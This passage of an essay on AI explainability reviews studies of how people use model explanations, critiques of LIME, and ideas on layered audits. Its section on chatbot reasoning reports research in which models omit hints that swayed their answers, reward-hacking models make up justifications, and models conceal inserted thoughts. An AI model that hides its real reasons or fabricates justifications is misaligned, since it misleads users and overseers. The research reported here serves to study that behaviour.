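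The model did well on ordinary flats, but one test flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. People who could see the formula could see the reason for the mistake, yet their own estimates were closer to the model's than those of people who couldn't see it.

The researchers ran four experiments to find out why:

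| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

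In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own. Those who saw the short formula guessed well, which was the one clear benefit of showing it, but this meant they started from a number that was too high. That starting number can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment dropped the guessing and the harm remained. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures distracted people from the flat itself. A sentence telling people to look at the odd mix of rooms removed the difference.

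The participants were online workers paid a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra for spotting the mistake, and they saw only one kind of model. Somebody whose own loan depends on a formula would probably read it more carefully. The formula distracted people who were guessing prices but was useful to specialists looking for a weakness. The researchers could see that it put a huge value on bathrooms, so they knew which flats it would misprice.

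### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, paid people for accuracy. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They saw an AI's recommended answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

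On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no real difference, at 88 per cent.

That average combines two effects that roughly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

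Several earlier studies had found that explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. When an AI is that far ahead, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their score, whether or not they have understood anything.

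Palod and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with language models. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave each of them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had to judge each answer and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

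| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

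The paper's abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". The figures only partly support that. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw nothing, so the reasoning seems to have informed them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of around 7 points. The 4-point rise could therefore be chance, as could the advantage of showing both sides, which was about 7 points on wrong answers.

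More worryingly, people felt they understood R1 best when they read explanations it hadn't written. After each problem, the participants rated whether the explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, but for only 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards from R1's answers.

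When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, but only 56 per cent of their judgements were right, compared with 67 per cent when they found the trace unhelpful. A trace that makes little sense may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

Other recent studies, several of them reviewed in *PaperTrail* (2026), suggest that sources and disclaimers would help more than a better argument. In one of these, from 2025, explanations made people rely more on a language model's right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people could check reduced their reliance on the wrong ones. A source gives the reader something outside the chatbot to compare the answer with. In another study, a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen also worked, whereas marking uncertain words slowed people down and didn't reliably improve their judgement.

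### Asking a chatbot why

A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot to explain it, or read its reasoning if the company shows it. In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of how far such reasoning can be trusted. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

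Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. When the hint was more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to keep things short.

Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems at first made it more likely to mention the hints it had used, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. Models that learned to choose wrong answers for a reward were the least likely to admit it. In most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time, and they often made up a justification. One model was asked what increases the risk of cancer and given a hint that pointed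 to fish. It argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test was artificial. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing any reasoning, so there was little need for the text to reflect how they reached their answers. On a harder problem, a model may have to work through the real steps in writing.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, asking 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a company trained its model mattered more than the model's size. So "chatbots hide their reasons" is too simple a lesson to draw from the 2025 figures. Young's counts are rough, though. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three different methods, the overall rates differed by up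 to 12.9 percentage points.

For the public, the gap between the reasoning and the final answer may matter more. Words that acknowledge a hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but a keyword count can't establish that, since an answer is usually shorter and a model may mention a hint only to reject it. Still, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn that there was a hint. Users of the leading commercial chatbots are in a similar position, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them a summary of the reasoning, according to Palod and colleagues.

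Models can also fail to mention influences other than hints. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a made-up thought into a model's reasoning, such as that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The researchers tested whether a model that followed the thought would admit it, and the paper's title gives their finding that models won't.

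*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for explanations that don't give the real reason for a model's answer, using prompts with nothing planted to cause them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that need opposite answers. Suppose a chatbot answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the reason for its answer. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

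*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as a failure, because a hint can influence the reasoning without appearing in it. In one example, the model stretched the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that has to stay clear, so that it could reach the hinted answer. The written steps may have produced the answer, and in that sense the reasoning is faithful. An engineer could learn something from this, but an ordinary user would see a strange argument and not know what had prompted it.

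Models can learn to describe themselves somewhat better. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, the models also got better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which weren't part of the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text, which is what users ask for, had weaker and mixed results.

A user can test whether something in a question influenced the answer by removing it and asking again in a new conversation, ideally several times. If the user is worried that the answer is wrong, asking for the case against it or for a source to check is more likely to help than asking the model to explain its answer.

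### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen, a philosopher and statistician at the University of Toronto and a law professor at Harvard, have a more basic objection to explaining unreadable models afterwards. They call the usual methods "insincere-by-design". They mean the explanations and aren't accusing the software of lying. Their main example is LIME, a popular program that explains one decision at a time by choosing the simple formula with the lowest value of

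mismatch with the real model near this person + penalty for complexity

LIME fits its formula to the model's behavior near one person, so another person can get a different formula. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a neural network to choose students by their grades and admission test scores. A straight line can follow the network's curved boundary closely for average applicants but poorly for unusual ones. A student with a very high test score who trusted the line would think an average grade of 3.0 was enough, when the network required 3.4. Two rejected students might also compare the formulas in their letters and find that each would have been admitted under the other's.

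They compare this to a court clerk who is asked by a prisoner why the judge refused him parole. The clerk doesn't know, but looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everybody who got parole had earned a school-leaving certificate in prison. The prisoner has no certificate, so the clerk gives that as the reason. This explanation fits the decisions and sounds respectable, but the judge may never have thought about certificates. If everybody who got parole had also worn a blue T-shirt and the prisoner hadn't, the T-shirt would have fitted equally well, and a program that looks only for a good fit can't distinguish between the two reasons.

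Gillian Hadfield, whom Babic and Cohen quote, thinks people need a justification more than an explanation. On this view, a bank that doesn't know why its model rejected an applicant can still tell them that their income or credit score was too low, as long as this is true and a legitimate ground for refusal. Appeal courts often treat judges this way, since they can examine the reasons a judge wrote down but not the judge's mind.

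Babic and Cohen reply that people use reasons to work out what will happen next. They describe two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but blames the distance between the planes, the pilot behind won't slow down at the next cloud, and they may crash. They also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites a lack of remorse, a legitimate ground that the judge never applies to white defendants. The pattern would be racist even though each justification would be acceptable on its own.

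Babic and Cohen seem right about this, at least for anybody who wants to act on the letter or check it for discrimination. They also have a good answer to the point about appeal courts. Judges may not know their own motives, so we can't ask for them, but a lender can choose a model whose real reasons it can state.

But their objection, like Rudin's criticism of imitations, doesn't apply to counterfactuals that the lender gets by running the model itself, such as those in the better letter. A lender that uses an approximation can also admit it. Babic and Cohen suggest something similar for the clerk, who could honestly say that nobody knows the judge's reason but that a certificate might have helped.

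True statements can still serve the lender more than the applicant. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that showing people the factors behind an output can manipulate them. The paper links this to indifference, which roughly means that whoever discloses the factors cares whether the disclosure has the desired effect but not whether it helps people see good reasons. Suppose the lender tests several true letters and finds that the one about income brings the fewest complaints, perhaps because people are embarrassed to argue about it. If the lender then sends that letter to every applicant for whom it is accurate, it will have chosen a true explanation for its effect on complaints.

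### What experts stop doing when they have to explain

In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), a paper about institutions in general, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about how having to explain affects the people who do it. Nguyen starts from a remark by the philosopher Onora O'Neill in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". Head teachers, for instance, may write references so bland that the reader learns nothing from them.

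Nguyen argues that transparency can change the work itself, whereas O'Neill's head teachers changed only what they wrote about their work. Experts often have reasons that a non-expert can't follow without years of training. If they have to justify every decision to the public, they may start to make only the decisions they can justify that way. Nguyen adds that some reasons make sense only to people who share a certain background, so a community made to explain itself to outsiders may give up what it understands best.

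Nguyen isn't against oversight. Nguyen's interview for the Prindle Institute's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) starts from the ordinary suspicion that officials or experts are wasting public money or have drifted from their task. Transparency does expose corruption, but it also harms expertise, and Nguyen thinks there is no neat way to get the benefit without the harm.

This could happen with models. Suppose the number of years applicants have lived at their address predicts repayment, but every letter that mentions it brings complaints. The lender may replace it with something that sounds fairer but predicts less well, and then refuse more people who would have repaid. A chatbot company could run into O'Neill's version of the problem. If people rate explanations by how satisfying they are, and the company trains its model on those ratings, the model will learn to write satisfying explanations.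 Palod and colleagues suspect that this already partly explains why one-sided arguments persuade people.

But lay people are sometimes right to object to a feature. When a lender can't explain to customers why a feature counts, the feature may reflect a real pattern that is hard to describe or a coincidence in the data, and the lender's own engineers may not know which. Having to explain a model to outsiders can also bring in knowledge that its builders lack, such as the medical knowledge needed to see the danger in the asthma rule. Nguyen's argument is strongest where outsiders have a lot of power and no relevant knowledge.

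### Layers, and people who check them

One response to these problems is to give different audiences different explanations. Ehsan told MIT Technology Review that an AI that diagnoses cancer should give an oncologist a very different explanation from the one it gives the patient. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommend tailoring explanations for the general public too. They warn that too much information wears people out, and that badly designed information can give them an illusion of control. Auditors and regulators, however, need complete information.

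The lender could arrange its explanations like this:

| Layer | For whom | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | Every refused applicant | The short explanation above |
| Details | Applicants who want to contest the decision, and their advisers | The full table of points, the record of the missed payment, how long it counts |
| Full access | An independent auditor | The formula, the training data, error rates by group, and the means to run the model |

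Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's workings until a user asks for them. Even with layers, the letter has to be right, because most people will read nothing else. Layers also help only if they agree, so that somebody with full access could catch a false statement in the letter.

An auditor could test whether a lender's refusal letters are true without understanding the model. The auditor would take 200 letters at random, make the changes each one says would have led to approval, and run the model again. If it approved all 200, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the lender's letters were wrong, since 0.985^200 ≈ 0.05. The test works equally well on a formula and on a neural network. It would catch Babic and Cohen's law school telling a student that a 3.0 was enough. To catch a lender that chooses which true statements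 to make in order to discourage complaints, the auditor would also have to compare the letters with other changes the lender could have mentioned.

Independent expert audits also partly address Nguyen's concern, because engineers can give other specialists their real reasons, including those that would sound odd in a letter. The public then has to judge only the audit's result. That is still a lot to ask, but the English citizens' juries handled a comparable question after a few days with experts.

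Like the developer, the specialists can't trace most of a large language model's answers to a cause. Nguyen's problem also remains, because the public now has to trust the auditors, who may come from the same industry and share its assumptions. How well auditors protect the public depends largely on who appoints and pays them. If the lender can replace an auditor after a critical report, the audit gives a refused applicant little more protection than the lender's own letter did.
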